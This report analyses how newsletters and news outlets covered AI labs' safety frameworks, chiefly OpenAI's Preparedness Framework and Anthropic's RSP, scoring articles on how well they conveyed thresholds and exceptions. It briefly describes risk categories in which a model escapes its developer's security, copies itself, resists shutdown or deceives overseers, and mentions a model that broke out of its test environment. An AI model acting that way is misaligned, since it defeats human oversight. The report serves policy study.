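# How specialist newsletters and mainstream news outlets read AI companies' safety frameworks

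## Safety frameworks, the outlets that cover them, and how to compare their coverage

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, how it tests for those abilities, and what protections must be in place when it finds them. Frameworks cover severe risks, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks, and four more have joined since. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*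 (2025), a survey by METR, the evaluation group that first proposed such frameworks.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but lets the developer define the thresholds. A sentence that a company wrote for itself can therefore become a legal duty. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, so the link between its RSP and the law is looser.

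Safety frameworks take time to read. OpenAI's 2025 version is 21 pages long, and some of its most consequential sentences are in an appendix. Most people who learn of a framework probably do so from a newsletter or a news report. This report compares seven releases and disputes between December 2023 and August 2026 to examine how much of the text reaches people that way and what officials do afterwards.

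### The parts of a framework

METR identified nine parts that recur across the twelve published frameworks and recorded which companies include each.

| Part | What it covers | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new protections | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Measures against theft of the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment protections | Access limits and barriers to misuse | 12 |
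| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often testing takes place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

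The counts record only whether a policy includes an element, so a vague sentence about halting development counts the same as a strict one. The pattern is still informative, because all twelve companies provide for revising their policies while a third set no conditions for halting development.

### One clause, step by step

The biological and chemical clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) shows how the main parts fit together. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but two weeks later its *Path to Astra* still rated the Astra model against the existing thresholds.

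A model with this capability can speed up biological and chemical research and open it to more people, for example by supplying expert knowledge or helping with laboratory work. Much of that help is useful, so OpenAI has to specify when it becomes dangerous.

That point is the threshold OpenAI calls High. A model reaches it if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help that people could not have had otherwise, and OpenAI compares it with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Help that a search engine already offered in 2021 does not count, and the bar does not rise as newer chatbots become ordinary tools. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is much more than the average member of the public has. "Known" excludes new pathogens, which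 fall under a higher threshold called Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can carry out the whole production process with laboratory tools and no human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate protections.

When a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls that meet its High standard, such as strictly limited access to the model and regular checks by third-party auditors. It must also have safeguards against misuse before "external deployment", so this clause does not require them while only OpenAI's own staff use the model. Its examples of misuse safeguards are training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, and verifying who they are.

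OpenAI runs automated tests with preset marks that indicate a model may have crossed the line, but no single score settles the question. Staff compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, weighs that report with any other evidence, then reviews a second report on the safeguards. The group makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the decision, can accept any remaining risk, and appoints the group's members. OpenAI adds in an appendix that its leadership can decide without the group's participation. The board of directors may reverse the decision.

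OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published with the framework, explains that the group advises and the leadership decides, but doesn't mention that the leadership can act without the group. A reporter who relied on the announcement alone would have described the chain of command accurately but missed its weakest point.

### Why the wording matters

Companies write, interpret and amend these clauses. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation on a proposed amendment and the chief executive decides, as with a model launch. The version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026. Four come with a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version. The list has no redline for version 3.0, which Anthropic describes as a comprehensive rewrite, so anyone who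 wants to know what changed has to compare two long documents or rely on somebody who did.

Small edits to a safety framework can weaken its requirements. In October 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. In the new version, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. That argument is fair, but the change still relaxed a requirement the company had just missed.

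In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 Security Standard, the level of protection against theft that it required for more dangerous models. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, people inside the company working for a capable foreign government. The amended version excluded sophisticated insiders whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic described the revision as minor. The edit was short, but it removed a class of potential thieves from the standard's scope.

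Exceptions can grow in the same way. Williams and Freund traced one through the early versions of the RSP. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In the second, it could lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Competition between companies makes that situation far more likely than the emergency. The exception was in a footnote, and many people kept treating Anthropic's promise to pause as unconditional until the company dropped the promise in February 2026.

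Revisions also tighten and clarify frameworks. Anthropic had defined one threshold as a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that "progress" could mean either the pace of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and within six weeks Anthropic had published a version specifying that it meant the pace of capabilities. This is a rare documented case of outside readers changing a framework's text. Later the same month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve outside reviewers of its risk reports.

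### Specialist newsletters

Specialist newsletters come from one writer or a small team and deal mainly with AI or AI policy. The most prolific is probably Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which usually publishes five posts a week, all free to read, including a long weekly survey of AI news. Mowshowitz may cover a single release in several posts. In April 2026 he covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in three parts, starting with its model card, the report on the model's tests and safety measures. He began less than a week after finishing his coverage of Anthropic's previous model.

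He openly acknowledges the drawbacks of working at that speed. He cannot fully check every fact, he often makes corrections after publication, and he edits quotations for length and readability, usually without marking the changes. Unmarked edits are harmless in commentary on the week's news, but they may mislead readers about a clause whose meaning depends on the word "external". He advises readers to check the original where it matters.

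The other newsletters publish on different schedules. Jack Clark's Import AI appears weekly and concentrates on research; in an undated biography, Clark puts its readership at 70,000 people a week. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which had over 23,000 subscribers in May 2026, is written for readers with no technical background. It came out every two weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to the center's archive. Its issues are shorter than Mowshowitz's, and the audio edition of the 24 November issue covers three stories in about fifteen minutes. Transformer, edited by Shakeel Hashim, publishes work by staff journalists and outside contributors. Obsolete is freelance journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter.

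Newsletters and mainstream outlets often share writers. The directory Reletter, for example, lists TIME, The New York Times, Nature and The Verge among the places Lovely has written for. The two readership figures also need some caution, because both come from the publishers and a subscriber who receives an email has not necessarily opened it.

Newsletter writers mostly work from published documents, since companies tend to offer interviews with executives to larger outlets. Mowshowitz tries to partly make up for this limited access by being gentle with sources, letting them take a remark off the record after they have made it, which ordinary journalistic practice does not allow. Clark is an executive himself, so he does not need to do this.

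### Technology desks and general news outlets

TIME, Fortune, TechCrunch and Axios employ reporters who cover technology full time. Their articles on a framework typically run from a few hundred to a little over a thousand words and appear within hours of the announcement. Axios is the tersest, with short paragraphs and bullet points. Specialised technology sites such as The Next Web and The Decoder publish about as quickly. Constantin's article on OpenAI's planned rewrite appeared in The Next Web on the evening of the announcement. It linked to an Axios report from the same day and included an explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of why the company had not been monitoring a model that broke out of its test environment.

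Access of this kind is the desks' main advantage. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for instance, TIME interviewed the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. An executive can explain motives that aren't stated in the framework. But an interview also gives the company a chance to choose which clause the story is about, and a reporter with a few hours before publication has little time to look for others.

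CNN and Reuters write for the general public, and The Wall Street Journal writes for business readers well beyond the technology industry. Their reports on frameworks are usually brief, except for the Journal's investigations, and appear more often at moments of conflict or commercial importance than after routine revisions. These outlets reach far more people than the newsletters do. Reuters claims to reach billions of people a day, largely because other newsrooms republish its copy, and News Corp, the Journal's owner, reported more than four million subscriptions to the paper in 2024. Among the technology desks, TIME advertises a combined print and digital audience of more than 100 million. These figures don't measure how many people read an article about a safety framework, and they aren't comparable with a newsletter's subscriber list. But they make it reasonable to assume that a detail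 in a Reuters report reaches more people than the same detail in the tenth section of a long newsletter post.

Coverage may be thin because newsrooms lack resources rather than interest. Hashim discussed the lack of resources in AI journalism, and the gap between what journalists and AI researchers expect of the technology, in an interview with Filan (2025) on episode *38.4* of the podcast AXRP. A desk that covers product launches, lawsuits, earnings and chips can seldom spare someone for two days to compare two versions of a policy.

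### Who has an interest in the story

Clark's interest is the most obvious. He discloses on *Import AI*'s information page that he co-founded Anthropic and was previously OpenAI's policy director. Anything he writes about either company's framework is therefore an interested party's account, however candid. The disclosure is easy to find on the website, but harder for someone who sees only a forwarded issue.

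The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the subjects its newsletter covers. Its press release of 18 November, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), announced a public statement against Anthropic on the eve of the company's stock market listing and described the center as having "joined a rare coalition" of signatories. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) was franker about the center's role, telling the newsletter's subscribers that the center had led the statement. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the issue and directs the center, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic with its own safety framework.

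Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*. Coefficient Giving has long funded work on AI risk. It also has personal ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, its principal donor, was an early investor in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, co-founded Open Philanthropy. Transformer states that it retains editorial independence from its funders. In principle, its funder's interest in AI risk could push its coverage towards alarm about AI, while the personal ties could push it towards sympathy for Anthropic.

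Mowshowitz earns money from voluntary subscriptions and from consulting, for which he charges $1,000 an hour, or half that for non-commercial projects he considers worthwhile. Clients can also commission posts from him. He names no clients in his published terms, so readers can't check whether a company he writes about has been one. Lovely is a reporter in residence at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology policy.

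Larger publishers have commercial ties to the companies they cover. OpenAI announced licensing or partnership agreements with News Corp in May 2024, with TIME in June 2024 and with Axios in January 2025. Reuters and CNN have made agreements with Meta, which also publishes a safety framework. TIME is also linked to Anthropic through its owners. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, bought the magazine with his wife, Lynne Benioff, in 2018, and Salesforce's venture fund invested in Anthropic in 2023.

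These are reasons to check an article, but not evidence against it. A writer with a stake in the subject may be the only one patient enough to read an appendix. In each case, readers can compare what the article reports with the framework itself.

### The reading test

There appears to be no published study that measures press coverage of AI safety policies, so this report compares coverage using its own six questions about each article.

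1. Does the article name a threshold? "High" counts. A general reference to dangerous capabilities does not.
2. Does it explain what capability crosses that threshold? For OpenAI's biological clause, the answer would be help that enables a novice to make a known weapon.
3. Does it name the safeguard that the threshold triggers, such as security controls or misuse filters?
4. Does it compare the text with the previous version? Reporting that a company has "updated" its policy is not enough; the article has to give at least one difference.
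5. Does it find a change that the company did not announce? A change counts if the company left it out of its public announcement, even if it recorded the change in an appendix or a changelog.
6. Does it give the conditions attached to any exception? An article passes if it reports when the company may relax a rule and what it must do first.

Two responses to OpenAI's 2025 framework show how coverage can differ on these questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described the structure of the new text, which bears on the first question. It named the two thresholds and explained that High requires protections before release and Critical requires them during development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* bears on the fourth question. It discussed the removal of persuasion from the list of tracked risks and reproduced the threshold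 that the 2023 version had set for it, so that readers could judge what OpenAI had given up.

Each of the seven cases ends with a small table of the articles compared. The scores in those tables are this report's own and rate only the articles listed, not the outlets. A newspaper whose article on a framework scores badly may have published a better one on another day or in another section. Some questions will not apply to every case. A company's first framework has no predecessor, and a dispute over whether a company kept its promises may involve no new text.

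The test also favours longer and later pieces. A writer with five thousand words has more room to name a safeguard than one with three hundred, and a post that appears four days after the announcement can draw on everyone else's reading. The test does not reward original reporting, so an article that reveals a suppressed disagreement inside a company without describing any of the framework's clauses would score zero. It does not measure accuracy either. An article can address all six points and get one of them wrong, and such errors need correcting in the text of each case because a yes-or-no table cannot record them.

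## OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, December 2023

OpenAI published its first safety framework on 18 December 2023, a month after its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Control of OpenAI was already a news story, and the framework added to it by letting the board overrule Altman. Much of the coverage therefore focused on the board, with much less on which abilities OpenAI considered dangerous.

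### The beta text

OpenAI's 27-page *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. This explicitly includes existential risk. OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. Low meant roughly that the model added little to what people could already find or do. Medium meant that it gave real help, for example by halving the time a skilled hacker needs for key tasks. A High or Critical rating restricted what OpenAI could do with the model.

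| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or anyone with basic training to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the production cycle without human help |
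| Persuasion | Matches the persuasiveness of a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Carries out open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, or escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research with no human involvement |

Every model would get two scores in each category. Staff would first test versions without safeguards, including some tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to get a pre-mitigation score, and then repeat the tests with the safeguards on to get a post-mitigation score. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. A model with High biological capability could therefore be released if its safeguards brought the score down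 to Medium, and OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough. Security requirements depended on the pre-mitigation score. If that score was High, OpenAI had to harden its systems against theft of the model, even if other safeguards lowered the post-mitigation score.

The rule on development left some room for judgement. OpenAI could continue working to make a model safer, and to make it more capable if the company could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

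OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative. Its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of test results, so outsiders could not tell how GPT-4, then the company's leading model, would score.

The chain of command was much the same as in the 2025 version, including the board's power to reverse decisions. A new Preparedness team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI noted in parentheses that the leadership could decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster".

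### Mowshowitz and the forum readers

Mowshowitz published *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* three days later. He worked through the announcement and then most of the document, quoting or paraphrasing the levels in all four categories. He was very happy that the framework existed and thought it better than he had expected. He liked OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling of effective computing power, because Anthropic had committed only to testing at every fourfold increase. He also said the framework was very vague in several places.

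His main complaint was that the thresholds were too high. On cybersecurity, he imagined a GPT-5 that let large numbers of moderately skilled people carry out serious attacks, as long as they kept helping it. Such a model would fall short of the High threshold, which required it to work without human intervention, so OpenAI could release it, though he doubted it should. He also thought Critical was too high, and wanted to replace "all software projects" with a majority of them, or even a substantial percentage.

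He called the chemical and biological levels a mess. He saw little difference between High, which covered help for someone with an introductory undergraduate course, and Critical, which covered help for anyone. He guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of such a course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. He gave OpenAI an "incomplete" on persuasion and wanted it to specify how many people a model had to persuade, of what, and under what conditions.

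He thought autonomy was probably the most important of the four categories. He would have stopped development at High, where a model could already do work on the path to improving itself. He thought any one of the three abilities listed under Critical would be an emergency, and that OpenAI should stop well before that point.

Mowshowitz also objected to the development rule, because a company that stops when its model reaches Critical has already built a Critical model, which someone could steal or which could do damage during training. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further training might plausibly bring a model to Critical. The framework partly addressed this. A forecast of Critical risk was enough to trigger the rule, and in one of OpenAI's example scenarios such a forecast halts training six months ahead. But training could resume once OpenAI judged that its safeguards would hold the score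 at High, even though the model's underlying ability would still reach Critical. Mowshowitz rejected this because nobody knew that training such a model was safe.

He welcomed the board's power to reverse decisions, which gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. But he thought the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board should each be able to veto a risky release. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against flying but not prevent it. He did not quote the parenthesis that allowed the leadership to bypass the advisory group, though it would have strengthened his case.

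Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) posted a summary of the framework the day it was published on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI safety, and called it a good day for the field. A day later, after thinking more about the definitions, he mostly withdrew his praise. He feared that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category, and he urged OpenAI to lower the thresholds in the final version.

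Stein-Perlman also noticed that OpenAI defined "deployment" in a footnote as releasing a technology "for external impact", so the release rule did not appear to cover use by OpenAI's own staff. Anthropic's policy did count internal use as deployment. In January, in another forum post, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash (2024) asked for different autonomy thresholds, clearer safeguard requirements and vetoes for people in safety roles.

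These readers were all worried about AI catastrophe, which may be why they found the thresholds too high. But their criticisms depended on the wording of the levels, which anyone could check.

### The board in the headlines

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) carried Bloomberg's report on the day of the announcement. It opened with the board's power to hold back a model that the leadership considered safe. The full Bloomberg story drew on an interview with Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team. It gave OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk, named the four risk levels and reported that OpenAI would release only models rated Medium or Low. It did not specify that these were ratings after safeguards, so readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI would never release a model with High capability.

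Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) mentioned the board in both its headline and its first sentence. The version that Pakistan's Express Tribune printed had four paragraphs, two of them background on ChatGPT and public anxiety over AI. Reuters mentioned cybersecurity and nuclear threats but none of the framework's risk levels.

Catherine Thorbecke's CNN article, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, also put the board in its headline but included considerably more of the framework's text. She quoted the rules on release and further development, including the term "post-mitigation", but did not explain what made a model High or Critical risk.

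Some outlets overstated the changes. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* reported that the board could overrule him on any decision, but the framework covered only decisions made under its own procedures. Business Insider's *OpenAI is giving its board veto powers over Sam Altman* (2023) presented the board's power over Altman as new, although the previous board had just fired him. In practice, the board gained a formal way to reverse a safety decision and the right to receive the paperwork without asking for it. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) correctly attributed the veto to the board in its first sentence, but its headline attributed the blocking power to a team that could only advise.

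Some reports gave the board's new power little or no space. The Washington Post's story, which the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted as *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, concentrated on Mądry, the specialists he wanted to hire and his early talks with the National Nuclear Security Administration. It discussed Altman's removal at some length but left out both the board's new power and the risk levels. It did report that the team would check whether models gave help with weapons beyond what people could find online, which is close to the line between Low and Medium. AFP mentioned Altman's removal in its second paragraph and the board's power in its last. In between, it explained the four categories in plain words, describing autonomy, for instance, as whether a model could escape its programmers' control.

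The technology desks followed the document's priorities more closely. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) opened with the scoring method, explained that OpenAI would score models before and after adding safeguards, and gave both rules. It also reported that the team responsible had only four members, useful context for the framework's promises. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* summarised OpenAI's two example scenarios, so readers could see how a model might move from High to Medium.

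None of the eight news reports from Reuters, Bloomberg, CNN, The Washington Post, AFP, Axios, Gizmodo and The Decoder defined any of the framework's risk levels. Lack of space can't fully explain this, because one sentence would have been enough to report that OpenAI would rate a model High if it enabled someone with a single undergraduate biology course to make a biological weapon. Readers would have learned more about the danger OpenAI had in mind from that definition than from the word "high".

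The Batch, a specialist newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, evidently read the framework less accurately than a news agency did. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* did try to define Critical, describing it as superhuman capability or, for autonomy, the ability to resist being shut down. That loosely follows OpenAI's reasoning but leaves out most of the actual tests. The newsletter also reported that OpenAI would not release a model that scored Medium after mitigation or High before it. In fact, OpenAI allowed the release of models that scored Medium after mitigation, and of models that scored High before it if safeguards lowered the score. The Batch also said the framework stopped short of existential risk, which OpenAI had included in a footnote.

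### Anthropic's policy three months earlier

Anthropic had no boardroom crisis when it published its first policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. VentureBeat interviewed Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish exclusively and focused its report on the company's definition of catastrophic risk and its AI Safety Levels. The newsletter Ben's Bites reported that Anthropic's current models were at Level 2 and that the company would not release a Level 3 model until testing had shown it to be safe.

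A much shorter item, apparently from The Verge, reported that Anthropic had not specified what else its policy involved. The wording comes from an unofficial copy on the site techyes and may be inaccurate. If it is accurate, the item was wrong, because Anthropic (2023) had published the policy with its announcement. The writer seems to have relied on VentureBeat's interview, which the item cites. OpenAI's framework received more prominent coverage in the general press, but reporters could miss a policy's contents even without a leadership dispute to distract them.

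### What officials had in front of them

OpenAI told governments about the framework before publishing it. In October 2023, it mentioned in its update for the UK AI Safety Summit that it was developing the framework. On 6 December, twelve days before publication, Mądry outlined it to a forum in the US Senate. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) listed the four categories and promised thresholds that would trigger changes in security, development and deployment, but OpenAI did not define them until it published the framework.

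The British government was already advocating such policies, which it called "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's response to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, welcomed this position and drew attention to the pause commitment.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk in their frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI's two rules fit that description, as does Anthropic's promise to pause. The resemblance doesn't prove that officials copied either company, because Britain had been promoting the approach before OpenAI published anything. It is even weaker evidence that a journalist or newsletter influenced them. OpenAI (2025) still cited both rules from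 the beta in a February 2025 update, written for the Paris summit, on its voluntary commitments.

The table applies four questions from the reading test. It omits the test's fourth and fifth questions, which cover changes from an earlier version, because OpenAI had no earlier framework.

| Source | Board in headline | Names a threshold | Explains the capability | Names a safeguard | Gives conditions of an exception |
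|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bloomberg | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thorbecke, CNN | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Washington Post | No | No | No | No | No |
| AFP | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Axios | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gizmodo | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The Decoder | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Batch | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stein-Perlman | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
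| Mowshowitz | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

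## OpenAI's rewritten framework, April 2025

OpenAI replaced the beta version on 15 April 2025, shortly before releasing its o3 model. Journalists could now compare the new text with the old one, and OpenAI described the differences in a blog post and in an appendix listing twelve changes. Neither description was complete, so what readers learned depended a good deal on whether a writer had gone beyond the blog post.

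### What OpenAI changed

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked category | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked together with chemical and biological ones | Research category |
| Model autonomy | One tracked category | AI self-improvement stays tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication become research categories |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
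| Reason for tracking a risk | Part of a minimal set of "tripwires" for catastrophe | Five criteria |
| Evidence that safeguards work | The same tests, repeated with safeguards on | A separate report on the safeguards |

Unlike research categories, tracked categories have thresholds. OpenAI promised to measure tracked capabilities for every release the framework covers and to prepare safeguards for those capabilities. For research categories, it promised to study the danger, develop tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible.

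A risk has to meet all five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the danger.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
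- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the process has started.

OpenAI credited Meta's framework as an influence on this list. The second criterion excludes dangers that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for demoting long-range autonomy and self-replication, whose threat models it considered immature. Mowshowitz replied that a risk does not go away because it needs more research. He wanted OpenAI to judge such risks qualitatively and to treat a suspected High capability as High. He was content with the demotion of nuclear risk, which OpenAI justified by noting that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that a bomb also requires fissile material.

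OpenAI had tracked self-replication and nuclear threats since 2023 and was now demoting them, but several news reports got the direction of these changes wrong. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI was adding new categories, including one for models that could replicate themselves. Three days later, Euronews' *OpenAI says it could 'adjust' AI model safeguards* (2025) listed self-replication and nuclear threats among the new risks that OpenAI was evaluating. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's blog post introduced the research categories without mentioning that some of their contents came from the tracked list. The appendix records the nuclear change, and a box in the main text explains both changes.

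OpenAI's reason for deleting the Low and Medium levels is also a little odd. It wrote in the appendix that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, yet Medium had been the limit for release in 2023. Mowshowitz accepted that the two levels had little practical effect, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models and every decent model was at least Medium by then. He still missed them, because the four-level scale had let outsiders discuss how close a model was to danger.

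Specialist readers disagreed about the new tracked category, AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that by the time OpenAI could confirm that pace, it would already have gone through at least three generations, and probably four. Stein-Perlman, in notes called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was less worried about the High threshold and thought models below it were not frightening in this category. None of the news reports gave either definition.

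### The removal of persuasion

The press gave persuasion the most attention. Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium in this category. In Fortune, Goldman and Kahn (2025) put the removal of persuasion in the headline and first sentence of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. They explained that OpenAI would rely instead on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning, and monitoring after release. The Decoder did not mention persuasion.

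Neither Axios nor Fortune explained what the persuasion levels had meant. In the 2023 text, a Medium model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, so reaching that level was unremarkable. OpenAI would have needed safeguards before release only if a model reached High, so the rewrite removed a restriction that had not yet applied to any model.

Fortune said in its headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as "a critical risk". A reader who knew the framework's levels could easily have misread this as a reference to the Critical rating, which OpenAI had not given any model for persuasion.

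Fortune interviewed several critics. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy institutes, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, and to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake to downgrade deception. The term "deception" was fair, because OpenAI's persuasion category in 2023 had included tests of deception and social engineering. A new research category for models that undermine their safeguards addresses part of this concern, but it covers models deceiving their overseers rather than voters or customers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OpenAI's openness but feared a trend in which companies stop prioritising a risk just as their models approach it.

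An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation, because persuasion is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made a related argument to Axios, saying the framework was for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all" of safety at the company. Stein-Perlman agreed with removing persuasion. He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had focused on.

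Mowshowitz disagreed strongly. He had considered the coverage of persuasion one of the best features of the first framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. OpenAI argued that many of the problems required solutions from society as a whole, and he accepted this for ordinary propaganda. But he did not see how society could deal with a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He also put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, the company's new model, whose reply described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

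His most interesting objection concerned the fifth criterion. He supposed that OpenAI had excluded persuasion because its harms were neither instantaneous nor irremediable. People can in theory reverse the effects of propaganda once they notice them, but a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them, and perhaps other AI systems, that there was nothing to reverse. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion had failed, and its explanation relied at least as much on the definition of severe harm. The objection holds either way, because a model that good at persuasion could also persuade people to cause deaths on a large scale.

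### The clause about rivals

Section 4.3 of the framework, "Marginal risk", covers the possibility that another company behaves recklessly. If a rival released a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and did little to prevent misuse, strict safeguards on a similar OpenAI model would prevent less harm, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. The marginal risk is the danger that OpenAI's model adds to what already exists.

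OpenAI set out the conditions as follows. Another developer must have built or released a system with High or Critical capability in a tracked category, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the same area, so a reckless biology model elsewhere would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. It must also:

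- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim

OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. The last condition also depends on the rival's safeguards, so if the rival has none, OpenAI could meet it with very few. The main constraint would then be the limit on overall risk, but OpenAI did not define a "meaningful" increase.

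OpenAI summarized the clause in two sentences in its blog post. In the first, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a "high-risk system" without comparable safeguards. The second began with "However" and listed the conditions. OpenAI left out the clause's application to Critical capability and to systems that a rival has built but not released, the restriction to a single area, and the promise to share evidence.

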